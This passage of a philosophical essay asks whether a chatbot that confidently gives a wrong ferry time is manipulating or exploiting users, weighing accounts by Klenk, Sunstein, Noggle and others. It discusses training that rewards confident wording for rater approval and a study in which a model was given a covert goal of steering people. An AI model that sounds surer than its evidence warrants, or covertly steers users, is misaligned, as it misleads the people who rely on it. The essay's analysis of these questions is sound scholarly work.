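In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

The visitor can see the ferry answer and would readily agree that they believe it because the chatbot stated it. Whether this counts as manipulation therefore depends on what has to be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, lists three possibilities: the intended result, the psychological mechanism, and the way the influence came about. The intended result isn't hidden, since anyone who answers a question expects people to believe the answer. The mechanism is partly hidden, because few readers notice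 that a missing hedge has raised their confidence. The way the influence came about is almost completely hidden, because the visitor can't see that the model gave 8:40 nearly as much probability as its answer, or that training may have favoured confident wording.

On that last reading the influence is covert, but to count as manipulation it must also exploit a weakness. A model that merely copies the way people write about timetables isn't targeting a weakness, so the answer is manipulative on this account only if someone tuned the wording to exploit people's habit of trusting whoever sounds sure.

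The usual objection is that a lot of manipulation happens in the open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, takes a case from Anne Barnhill in which a father who thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She can see exactly what he is doing, but she eventually feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk adds the case of a woman in online marketing who starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and why companies do it, but she begins to doubt her plans anyway.

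Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target notices it. Whether the father manipulated his daughter would then depend on how perceptive she was. Governments might prefer to teach the public to spot manipulation, which is easier than regulating the manipulators. A chatbot company could benefit from the same loophole by displaying a notice that its chatbot sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong. Under this definition, nobody who understood the notice would count as manipulated, even if the company changed nothing else and the chatbot's confident wording still swayed them.

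### Bypassing reason

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) calls a statement or action manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Klenk attributes a similar view to Wilkinson. The ferry answer seems to fit this description well, because the visitor has nothing to reflect on except that the chatbot produced it.

The account may count too much as manipulation, and also too little. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may tell smokers nothing new and work through disgust, yet they aren't obviously manipulative. Peer pressure often is manipulative, but a teenager can think carefully about the consequences of disappointing friends before accepting a cigarette. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein himself is now sceptical that any exact definition captures the everyday concept, and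 his 2025 book looks for an approximate one that could support a legal right against manipulation.

A worse problem for the charge against chatbots is that a harbour master who has just read the timetable may also answer just "9:40", which engages the visitor's reflection no more than the chatbot's answer does. Sunstein could reply that her answer engages it *sufficiently*, because there is nothing here to deliberate about. But then the verdict depends on what counts as sufficient, and we need to know what makes one unexplained answer acceptable and another not. Klenk makes a related complaint, that Sunstein's definition relies on an unstated theory of which influences are appropriate.

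### Why trust cannot be the fault by itself

Klenk uses testimony as a counterexample to the idea that influence is manipulative when it bypasses reason. People who judge a source credible often accept what it tells them without conscious deliberation, "yet testimony is unlikely to be a form of manipulation." If he is right, critics of chatbots need to show more than that users believe answers through trust, since nearly everyone who asks for directions does the same.

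Influence through trust counts as manipulation only if something else is wrong. For example, the answer might lack warrant, or the speaker might have chosen the wording for its effect on the hearer.

Making a claim without warrant isn't necessarily manipulative. A friend who unknowingly reads you the time from a stopped watch has no reliable basis for what he says, but he isn't manipulating you. Choosing words or a tone for their effect isn't necessarily manipulative either. Suppose a crew member on a smoking ferry knows where the lifeboats are and tells the passengers in a loud, firm voice to get them moving. She isn't manipulating them, because she wouldn't have used that voice to send them in a direction she had only guessed.

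A ticket seller who has noticed that firm answers bring bigger tips might give every answer firmly, whether he has looked it up or made it up. His manner looks manipulative even on mornings when he has read the timetable, because his firmness depends only on the tips it brings and not, like the crew member's, on what he knows.

Influence through trust seems to become manipulative when someone or something selects a sign of warrant for its effect on the hearer, and would have selected it with or without the warrant. Whether a given answer has warrant matters for a different reason, since it affects how likely the hearer is to be misinformed.

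Chatbots clearly meet half of this description, because their plain wording on short factual questions is nearly independent of whether the answers are right. The other half, that something selected the wording for its effect, is harder to establish. A stopped clock meets only the first half, since its display is independent of the time but nobody selected it to impress anyone. The remaining two accounts differ on whether such selection requires an intention.

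### Trickery

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. On this account, influence through trust counts as manipulation when it has that aim. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Iago makes Othello believe falsely that his wife is unfaithful and feel a jealousy she has done nothing to deserve.

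This account handles testimony well. The harbour master doesn't count as manipulative, because he or she is trying to give the visitor a true belief, while the friend who invents a ferry time does. But the chatbot's answer doesn't count as manipulation either, because nobody at the company wanted the visitor to believe there was a 9:40 ferry, and everyone there would presumably have preferred a correct answer.

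A critic could instead locate the trick in the visitor's confidence in the false belief about the ferry, which was higher than the model's signals supported. If excessive confidence counts as a fault, a company that deliberately made users surer than they should be would be tricking them, even about answers that turned out to be true. Supporters of the trickery account disagree about who or what determines whether something is faulty. Claudia Mills and Noggle, in his early work, required the manipulator to regard the belief or reason as bad, while Jason Hanna requires it to be bad in fact. On Mills's version, raters who just like a clean sentence trick nobody, and neither do developers who defer to them. On Hanna's version, their opinion of the confidence doesn't matter, but someone must still use the influence intentionally.

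Nagging, charm and peer pressure are the standard counterexamples to the view that manipulation is trickery. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, for example, plants no false beliefs. Noggle responded in 2025 with a broader theory, that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. A parent who gives in to nagging makes the mistake of acting against their own better judgement.

Klenk discusses a case in which nobody intends to induce a mistake. Website software can test several page designs on visitors and automatically install the one that sells most. That design may rely on a trick, such as making a subscription hard to cancel, although the owner only asked for higher sales and never looked at how the page achieved them. Klenk thinks the owner may still count as acting manipulatively, out of indifference to how the page works. A chatbot whose confident wording was selected in training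 would resemble this page much more than Iago, who deceives deliberately.

At least one current industry definition nonetheless includes intention. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro talk to people about public policy, finance or health in experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The model always had the covert goal of steering people towards one option. In one condition the researchers also told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone.

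The study found that a model's use of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. The study's design matters more for the ferry case than this result does, because the model was assigned a covert goal. Nobody gives an ordinary chatbot a covert goal about ferries, so the study can't show whether such a chatbot's everyday wording is manipulative.

### Indifference to revealing reasons

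Klenk's own account asks what the influencer leaves out. In the 2021 paper, someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for it. Klenk first called such influence careless. He later changed the word to "indifferent", because manipulators often plan with great care. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, sets out the current version, which has two conditions:

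1. The influence is purposeful. It aims at some effect and is not an accident.
2. The aim of revealing reasons to the person does not explain the choice of means.

Other philosophers had suggested parts of this. Mills wrote that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. Marcia Baron described someone who is intent on getting their way and reckless about how, possibly without realising it. Moti Gorin imagined a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she has calculated that arguments are the best way to win. Klenk counts her as manipulative too, because although her reasons are good, that isn't why she offers them. He also classes bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without regard for truth, as one kind of manipulation.

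The harbour master's "9:40" doesn't show the visitor the timetable, so it isn't obvious how her answer reveals a reason, as it must if it isn't to count as manipulation. Klenk admits that the idea of revealing reasons needs more work. The assurance view offers one way to develop it, by treating a trustworthy speaker's word as itself a reason to believe. The harbour master answers plainly because she has read the timetable, and would have said "some time after nine, I think" if she hadn't. The visitor can therefore tell from her wording whether there is a reason to believe her. The ticket seller's firmness gives no such information, and revealing reasons played no part in his choice to sound firm.

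Klenk suggests two tests for indifference. The first, from the 2021 paper, is whether the influencer would have used the same means even if those means had revealed no reasons. The second, from the 2024 paper, compares the influencer's actual output with what the influencer would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. For the ferry question, that alternative might be "I'm not sure whether it's 9:40 or 8:40, so check the timetable," which is very different from the actual answer.

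But that comparison can't separate indifference from incompetence, because an honest but muddled clerk would also fall short of the ideal answer. The older test separates them better. Zhou and colleagues' study of a reward model comes close to a direct trial of that test, because the model scored plain openings higher than hedged ones even when no answer followed.

### Purpose without intention

A chatbot probably doesn't have aims in the way a ticket seller does, so the account can apply to one only if influence can be purposeful without intention. Klenk thinks it can. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a blog post from the same series as *Rethinking Manipulation*, uses the example of YouTube's recommender system. The system doesn't want anything, but its influence on viewers isn't accidental, because it is optimised to select videos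 that keep people watching.

The second condition can also be read in terms of function. On this reading, a system's offer of a video is manipulative if its function is only to hold attention rather than to give the viewer reasons, for instance about whom to vote for. This is true even if the video happens to be an excellent lecture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers are more cautious and say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely like manipulation. Which description is right affects how much blame the word "manipulation" carries.

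An influence can have a function even if nobody designed it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because that is why they evolved. On this common account of function, the function of a chatbot's confident wording is whatever effect caused training to favour it.

### Whether training on preferences supplies a purpose

Klenk wrote in 2024 that applications like ChatGPT could not yet optimise their output for any goal except predicting text. He expected the worry about machines manipulating people on their own to apply mainly to future systems, such as a customer-service program that optimised its replies for sales. On that description, ChatGPT's wording would not meet the first condition.

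A base model is trained to match text, regardless of how that text affects readers. Its unhedged wording can mislead, but training did not select that wording to influence anyone.

Chatbots are also trained on human preferences. In the same paper, Klenk discusses this training mainly as a way to remove manipulation, since raters could mark down manipulative outputs, though he doubts that people are good enough at spotting them. But the training also undermines the claim that these systems only predict text. Ratings reflect how outputs affect people, so if training favours a way of writing because people rate it highly, pleasing people is at least part of the function of writing that way.

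One objection to calling a chatbot's wording purposeful influence on the visitor is that raters' reactions shaped it, not the visitor's. This difference seems small, because a salesman who perfects his patter on one set of customers is still using it on the next.

The other gap is between approval and belief. Training selected the sure wording because raters preferred it, but they may have preferred it because they found hedges tedious, not because it made them believe the answer. If so, the function of the wording is to please, and the visitor's confidence in 9:40 is a side effect, like a viewer's opinions about a politician after an evening of recommended videos. Klenk's definition requires an aim to make someone do, think or feel something. Making people like an answer meets that requirement, but it shows only that the wording manipulates them into liking the answer. To show that the wording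 also manipulates the visitor's belief, the critic has to add that raters liked sure answers at least partly because such answers seemed more likely to be right. The confidence heuristic makes this plausible, but the evidence on raters doesn't establish it.

A system may also not learn the behaviour its reward favours. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour raises its reward in training. They warn that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to manipulate. But a system with too little data, training or capacity may never act on that incentive, and another system may behave manipulatively without one, by imitating manipulative text from the internet.

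So one has to show that the reward changed the wording, not just that the reward existed. Leng and colleagues came closest to showing this, but only for the confidence figures that small models stated. Chatbots trained on preferences therefore probably meet the first condition to some degree. It is unknown how much of their plain wording comes from this training and how much from the text they first imitated.

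### Who benefits from the visitor's belief

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, also drop intention, but they replace it with benefit. On their definition, a language system's output is manipulative if a person takes something from it and responds in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of these reasons:

- the output bypassed the person's rational deliberation
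- the person adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief
- the person was under pressure, because the system would impose a cost for refusing.

A system benefits when it improves by the measure used in its training, such as by earning a higher reward. Kenton and colleagues include the benefit clause to separate manipulation from error. Systems make errors for many reasons, including chance, and nobody can remove them all, but developers can change what benefits a system.

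The clause has a strange result in the ferry case. The visitor adopts a false belief and lingers over dinner, which does not benefit the chatbot. But if a rater had believed the same sentence during training and given it a high score, the chatbot would have benefited. The clause would therefore count the sentence as manipulation when it misleads the rater but as an error when it misleads the visitor, unless the company also trains the model on its users' reactions. Kenton and colleagues warn that a badly designed training process could teach a system to manipulate people into giving it better feedback.

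Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception, adapted from research on animal signals, describes the ferry answer even more closely. A signal is deceptive if it seems to mean something false and the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would make sense if that meaning were true. An unhedged statement seems to mean that the speaker has grounds for it. Kenton and colleagues made one change to the biologists' definition, so that withholding a signal can also be deceptive. Competing animals have no duty to warn each other, but people expect an AI system to cooperate with them. A missing hedge could be a withheld signal of this kind, but it would be deceptive only if leaving it out benefited the system.

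They concede that their definition of manipulation may be too broad. A joke that depends on a brief misunderstanding fits it, and so does a novel with a surprising twist, if the system gains from the reader's reaction. Klenk objects, for a different reason, to definitions that join several conditions with "or", because such definitions don't explain what a guilt trip and a false belief have in common, or why both deserve the same name.

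Laura Weidinger, who co-wrote this paper, also worked on the 2026 study whose definition requires deliberate subversion. The two papers had different purposes, but the change in definition shows that even people at the same company have not settled whether manipulation requires intent.

### Objections to the indifference view

The view that influence is manipulative unless it is explained by revealing reasons covers a great deal. Klenk accepts that it covers very many economic transactions, because sellers seldom choose their methods in order to show buyers their reasons. It also covers parents who get a small child to put on a coat by making it a race. Klenk replies that "manipulation" is a neutral description and that whether a particular case is wrong is a separate question, so the parents' race can count as manipulation even though there is nothing wrong with it.

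The reply saves the definition but somewhat weakens the critic's case against chatbots. In everyday speech, saying that someone manipulated you is a complaint, but on Klenk's definition it only describes how the influence came about, so a company could agree that its chatbot's tone is manipulative and ask what is wrong with that.

Klenk also worries that his view might count all generative AI as manipulative. In 2021 he wrote that most artificial intelligence could not even understand causes, let alone the relation between a reason and what it supports, so it might be unable to aim at revealing reasons. That worry applies if the view is worded in terms of aims, but a version worded in terms of function doesn't require a system to understand reasons. The function of a pocket calculator's display is to show the right sum, even though the calculator understands nothing. Similarly, a chatbot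 that Damani and colleagues trained to match its stated confidence to its accuracy gives its figures because they inform the reader, or at least because training rewarded informative ones. On the functional version, it therefore differs from a chatbot whose confidence figures rose because raters liked them.

An answer is also hard to classify when it gives real reasons in a tone that training selected for approval. Suppose the chatbot links to the current timetable and adds, cheerfully and without a hedge, that the last boat leaves at 8:40. The visitor opens the link and sees that this is true. Gorin's example of the politician suggests that good reasons don't stop the tone from being manipulative. But the tone made no difference here, because the visitor would have believed the timetable however the chatbot introduced it. The definition describes how someone tries to influence a person,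 and Klenk says that it doesn't settle when the person ends up manipulated. So the critic can call the tone manipulative without claiming that it manipulated this visitor. That second claim is stronger for someone who never opens the link, as most participants never did in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues.

A company might object that it trains its models to be correct as well as pleasing. That is true, and it makes the models more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily affect their wording. Suppose training gives 1 point for a right answer and an extra 0.2 for sounding sure. A model with a confidence of 0.4 can expect 0.6 points for a plain answer and 0.4 for a hedged one. The plain answer is ahead by 0.2 at every level of confidence, so the model learns always to sound sure, however large the reward for being right. Correctness affects the wording only if the two rewards depend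 on each other. If sounding sure earned an extra 0.2 when the answer was right and lost 0.2 when it was wrong, the same model would expect

0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.36

for the plain answer, less than the 0.4 for the hedged one. It would do better to hedge whenever its confidence was below 0.5. Its plain answers would then tell users something, and revealing reasons would be part of the explanation for them.

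Real training is much messier than this. Raters may mark down a confident answer if they notice that it is wrong, which partly links the two rewards. But the link is weakest on questions that raters, like users, can't check.

Finally, a defender who calls the ferry answer simply an error is only partly right. Nothing in the chatbot's training favoured 9:40 over 8:40 for its effect on readers, and the company gains nothing from stranded tourists. But training may have favoured the confident wording for that effect. If so, making the visitor believe so firmly in the wrong ferry could count as manipulation, even though the wrong time was an error.

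### Four answers about the last ferry

The accounts are easiest to compare on cases that sound alike. In all four cases below, the visitor asks about the last ferry and is told "9:40", without qualification.

In the first case, the harbour master has just checked the current timetable, and she is right. In the second, a clerk who hasn't checked confidently states a time to keep the queue moving, and it happens to be correct. In the third, the harbour master reads from a timetable that the ferry company replaced that morning without telling her. The fourth case is the chatbot, assuming that training favoured its confident wording because raters liked it.

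| Who answers | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour master with the current timetable | No | Yes | No | No |
| Clerk who guesses correctly | Yes | Yes | Yes, about what the clerk knows | Yes |
| Harbour master with the old timetable | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot with wording that raters liked | Only if someone targeted a weakness | Yes | Only if someone meant to mislead | Yes, by its function |

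The column for bypassing reason is based on the assumption that accepting an answer without conscious deliberation is enough to bypass reason. On that assumption, all four cases get the same verdict, so the test can't distinguish the harbour master from the clerk, which is Klenk's point about testimony.

The clerk's case shows that a true answer can still be manipulative. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, imagines a version of *Othello* in which Desdemona has been unfaithful. Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how Iago led him to it. The visitor has a milder version of that complaint against the clerk, and so do people who receive chatbot answers that are right only by luck. In the example of 100 answers, the model had low confidence in 40, of which 16 were right and 24 were wrong. If the confident wording of the wrong answers is manipulative,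 so is the confident wording of the 16 right ones, even though those did not lead anyone to act on false information.

The harbour master with the old timetable does more damage than the clerk, but she has not manipulated anyone. She spoke without hedging because she had good grounds for what she said, and she would have hedged without them. Her example is the best argument for keeping "manipulation" separate from "misinformation". A company is in much the same position when its chatbot retrieves an official timetable that turns out to be wrong.

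The hidden-influence and trickery accounts apply only if a person behind the chatbot's wording exploited a weakness or meant to mislead. The indifference view doesn't require such a person, and it separates the clerk and the chatbot from both harbour masters without treating trust itself as suspect, so it fits the charge best. However, a verdict of manipulation implies the least about wrongdoing on this view, which also depends on an assumption about training that researchers have only partly tested. They could test it further by training two copies of a base model on the same questions, one with a reward that ignores how sure an answer sounds and one with ordinary human ratings. If both copies stated doubtful answers equally plainly, the chatbot would belong with the stopped clock.

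Klenk also argues, in a 2022 chapter, that for a person to have been manipulated, regardless of what did it, an injustice must explain their belief or behaviour. He argues that Othello's beliefs would be just as much the product of manipulation if Iago were a machine. On this account, the chatbot need not have intentions or even count as a speaker. The visitor has been manipulated if someone owed them wording that matched the model's confidence and they would not have relied on 9:40 with that wording.

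## Whether anyone's trust is being exploited

Suppose the visitor had asked a café owner about the last ferry. The owner hasn't looked at a timetable for months but says "9:40" without hesitating, because a visitor who thinks the boat leaves late will stay for dinner. The owner has clearly exploited the visitor's trust. The chatbot gave the same answer in the same tone, and the company behind it also makes money from people who ask it questions, but it is less clear that the company exploited anyone.

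### Who is vulnerable, and who gains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of their vulnerability for one's own benefit. A chess player who uses a weakness in an opponent's defence does nothing wrong, so most philosophers make unfairness part of the definition.

Baier's definition of trust implies that anyone who trusts is vulnerable, and *Exploitative Epistemic Trust* (Dormandy, 2020) applies this to testimony. A hearer who takes a speaker's word may be misinformed and act on the mistake. Often the hearer was already vulnerable, having asked only because they didn't know the answer.

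*Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause* (2014) discusses Mikhail Valdman's stricter view that wrongful exploitation means extracting excessive benefits from someone who cannot reasonably refuse. The ferry visitor could have walked to the harbour and read the timetable, so their case seems not to meet Valdman's condition. The condition is easier to meet if someone with a worrying symptom asks a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor.

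But Valdman's condition suits people who lack alternatives better than people who lack information, because people can refuse a bad offer only if they can tell it is bad. Someone who buys a used car with a hidden fault was free to walk away, but the sale was still unfair. The visitor would probably have gone to the harbour if the chatbot had shown that the model's confidence in 9:40 was only 0.4.

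The exploiter must also gain. The encyclopedia contrasts medical students whose seniors insult them with interns who work long hours for low pay. The insults are abuse, but nobody profits from them, whereas hospitals or patients may well profit from the interns' cheap labour. A chatbot company gains users, subscriptions and favourable ratings when people like its answers. This is exploitation only if the company gains by using the visitor's vulnerability, since a doctor also earns fees from sick people without exploiting them.

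The café owner passes this test easily, since an honest "I'm not sure" might have lost the sale of a dinner. It is harder to say what the company would have lost by hedging. In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, first-person hedges made people less willing to use a system, but impersonal ones did not. If a company could hedge its doubtful answers without losing users, its only gain from sounding sure would be the money it saved by not fixing the problem.

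Saving money can be enough for exploitation. Dormandy describes a contractor who paints a house with the cheapest paint available without checking what is in it. The paint turns out to be toxic and harms the occupants' health. The contractor meant to do a safe job but profited by neglecting to check. Dormandy counts this as exploitation, although the encyclopedia treats it as an open question whether anyone can exploit a person by mistake.

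A company that releases a chatbot whose wording doesn't match its confidence is in a similar position to the contractor, and it may know more. OpenAI's charts showed that GPT-4 was less calibrated after reinforcement learning than before. That makes it harder for the company to plead ignorance, though it doesn't show that anyone there wanted users to be too confident.

### Better off, but not as well off as they should be

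Users can benefit from a chatbot and still be exploited, so a company can't rebut the charge just by saying that most of the chatbot's answers are right and many are free. In a standard example, a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. Both sides gain, since the hiker would rather pay than die. Alan Wertheimer explains the exploitation by comparing the sale with a fair one, which would have left the hiker better off.

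The example of 100 chatbot answers can show the same pattern. Suppose that looking something up takes ten minutes and always gives the right answer. A right answer from the chatbot saves those ten minutes, and a wrong answer that the user believes wastes twenty. The user believes every plain answer and looks up every hedged one, so hedged answers save no time.

| How the chatbot words its answers | Minutes saved by right answers | Minutes lost to wrong answers | Net saving |
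|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 plain | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| The 40 doubtful ones hedged, the rest plain | 540 | 120 | 420 |
| All 100 hedged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chatbot that never hedges leaves the user 100 minutes better off than having no chatbot, but 320 minutes worse off than the one that hedges its doubtful answers. If each wrong answer wasted more than about 23 minutes, the user would be better off with no chatbot than with the one that never hedges, and a night on the island wastes far more time than that.

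In the desert, the water seller keeps the money that the hiker overpays, but here nobody receives the 320 wasted minutes. To show exploitation, the critic has to find something the company gets in return, such as users it would have lost by hedging or work it avoided. Without such a gain, the visitor has only suffered from a badly made product.

The critic must also show that the second row is what users are fairly owed. A company might say that it meets the market standard, since rival chatbots also state doubtful answers without hedging. John Locke thought that the market price was the just price. He thought it wrong to charge a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100, but not wrong to charge everyone what the market will bear. The market is a fair standard for anchors because buyers can see what they are getting. Chatbot users can't see how doubtful each answer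 is, and the harm falls mainly on those who can't check, such as a visitor who misses the boat because he doesn't know, as an islander would, that "9:40" is wrong.

Wood (1995) argues in *Exploitation* that to exploit people is to use them by taking advantage of a vulnerability. On his account, exploitation is not unjust by definition, and when it is bad, this is usually because it is degrading. The visitor can therefore object to a company for using people's ignorance to keep them satisfied, without having to calculate a fair share of the benefits. But that objection, too, assumes that the company benefits from the ignorance.

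### Betrayal and misplaced trust

Exploiting people's trust is different from betraying it, and Dormandy separates both from merely disappointing it. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at the airport. If a flat tyre stops you, you disappoint your friend's trust but don't betray it, because you did what you reasonably could. If you miss your friend because you lost track of time reading a novel, you disappoint their trust and betray it. If you forget the promise but happen to meet your friend while looking for a lost briefcase at the airport, Dormandy thinks you have arguably betrayed their trust, even though they get the lift.

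In the example of 100 answers, the 16 that were right by luck resemble that lift from the airport. Users got the truth, but without the care that plain wording suggests.

However, Dormandy holds that this kind of betrayal is possible only in a relationship where the other party has accepted the trust and intends to honour it. As far as anyone can tell, a chatbot has no such intention. Visitors who trust a chatbot as they would trust a friend have misplaced their trust, but nobody has betrayed it unless the company accepted it on the chatbot's behalf.

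Misplaced trust can still be exploited. Visitors to a harbour might keep asking a man for sailing times because his navy jacket looks like the ferry company's uniform. If he tells them that he doesn't work there, he does nothing wrong. If he instead guesses the times because grateful visitors tip him, he exploits them, even though he never agreed to be their guide. He would be more to blame if he had bought the jacket to pass as staff.

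Chatbot companies know that people take fluent, unhedged sentences as a sign of knowledge, and they decide how to train and present their chatbots. So they can't claim that they merely happened to be mistaken for a reliable source. In *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) argue that the concept of misinformation doesn't capture how communicators exploit the commitments and entitlements that normally make assertions trustworthy. Their examples include leaving information vague for private gain. Leaving out a hedge could also be this kind of exploitation if someone gains by it.

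A speaker can exploit hearers even by telling them the truth. Dormandy imagines a creative director who dominates every meeting with her charm and knowledge. Her colleagues learn true things from her, but they stop contributing what they know and let her shape decisions to suit herself. A chatbot that was always right could exploit its users in a similar way if its maker profited when they stopped working things out for themselves. The problem would then be users' dependence on the chatbot, which better calibration would not fix.

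### Bullshit, carelessness and user error

Perhaps "exploitation" is the wrong word. In their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of the term. A bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of it to hide it. They argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit at least in the weaker sense of text made without concern for truth, whether or not it also tries to mislead people about what it is doing.

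*The Polite Liar* explains how there can be "bullshit without bullshitter". On this account, an assertion is bullshit when its force depends on the impression it makes on the audience and not on the evidence. The paper proposes a ratio to measure the excess:

Φ = expressed confidence / support from evidence

A value near 1 means the two match. If model confidence is used as a rough substitute for evidence, the ferry answer scores 1/0.4, or 2.5. The paper presents the ratio as an ideal and describes measuring evidential support as an unsolved problem.

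Developers do reward correct answers, so the paper goes too far in claiming that truth plays no part in what training rewards. But rewarding correctness may not affect how sure the answers sound, and it doesn't when training also gives a fixed bonus for sounding sure. "Bullshit" therefore describes the ferry answer's tone better than its content. The ferry time was the model's best guess, but the visitor could infer nothing from the absence of "I think".

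Even if the tone is bullshit, it may not have exploited anyone. A man in a pub who talks at length about ferries he has never taken is bullshitting, but he gets nothing from his listeners except their attention.

In a 2024 paper on whether language models have a legal duty to tell the truth, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell prefer the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident output that contains subtle errors, oversimplifies or lacks references. Much of the harm builds up slowly in science, education and public debate, so there may be no single victim with a good case. They find that European law imposes duties to tell the truth only in limited settings, and propose a broader duty for companies that provide these models.

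An advantage of the idea is that nobody needs to prove intent or profit. But no company could make every answer true, and a duty to make reasonable efforts would leave open how many errors are too many. A duty to match the wording of answers to the model's confidence would be easier to audit, since a regulator could compare wording with confidence over thousands of questions. It would not address wrong answers in which the model has high confidence.

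Negligence is the more familiar legal idea. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for it in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. In the example of 100 answers, hedging the 40 doubtful ones makes users spend 160 minutes looking up 16 right answers, but saves them the 480 minutes they would have lost to 24 wrong ones. Hedging the other 60 would take 540 minutes of their time and save only 120. By Hand's test, leaving out the first set of hedges would be negligent unless the burden of building the system outweighed the net saving of 320 minutes. Leaving out the second set would not be negligent.

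Negligence fits the ferry case well because it requires no gain. A charity that ran the same chatbot at a loss could be just as negligent as a company. Negligence also overlaps with exploitation, since Dormandy's contractor was careless and profited from it. A critic who can show that a company fell short of reasonable care has a complaint, and needs evidence of gain only to call the failure exploitation.

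Others would blame the visitor, who relied on an unsourced answer for something that mattered and could have checked it. This is partly fair, just as a hotel guest who misses a flight because a stranger in the lobby guessed the time shares the blame. But Levy, in *In trust we trust*, gives a reason not to put all the blame on the hearer. Levy discusses two betrayals of trust in roughly academic settings, one involving hoax papers submitted to journals, and argues that they don't show that people should trust less, because gaining knowledge depends on trust and people can't deliberately trust less in such settings.

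This doesn't fully apply to chatbots. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, people learned to discount misleading confidence once they saw which answers were wrong. Someone who has just discovered several mistakes has more reason to check the next answer than a first-time user does.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. The participants often noticed an overconfident tone but tended to miss flattery and long-windedness. They variously held companies, the model and users responsible, and often described the responsibility as shared or unclear. Seeing a neutral reply alongside probably made overconfidence easier to spot than it was for the ferry visitor, who saw only one sentence.

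### What companies invite users to expect

The visitor's complaint would be much simpler if a company promised that its chatbot would admit doubt. The closest thing to such a promise is each company's document describing how it wants its models to behave.

In the 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, honesty and transparency require a model to tell the truth about its knowledge and actions and to be open about its doubts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Acting with care includes doing work that people can rely on. It shouldn't matter that the visitor never asked how certain the chatbot was, since models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains.

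In the version of its constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. The ferry answer would directly violate this standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Both approaches lead to telling the visitor that the chatbot isn't sure and that they should check the timetable.

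The two companies give the requirement different kinds of force. OpenAI ranks its instructions. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* outlines an early-2025 version in which "Do not lie" was a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline. Under the October 2026 version, a user can explicitly override a user-level principle, but context alone can override a guideline. If a company treats lying as more serious than hiding doubt, its model may avoid statements it recognises as false but still state a weak guess without expressing doubt.

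OpenAI's new version also warns that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities. If raters' approval has led a chatbot to word its answers more confidently than its grounds justify, the result conflicts with the company's stated aim.

OpenAI's Model Spec states how the company wants its models to behave, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) describes the document as a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

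Published aims still have some moral weight. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that people and institutions need clearer expectations of how its models should behave. A company that has said publicly that a model should be truthful about its uncertainty can't easily argue that no reasonable user would expect it to be. The documents give critics a standard to apply, but they probably don't explain why the visitor believed the answer. Few people read a company's policy before asking about a ferry, and the way the chatbot answered is what invited the visitor's trust.

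### Whether a notice can take back an assurance

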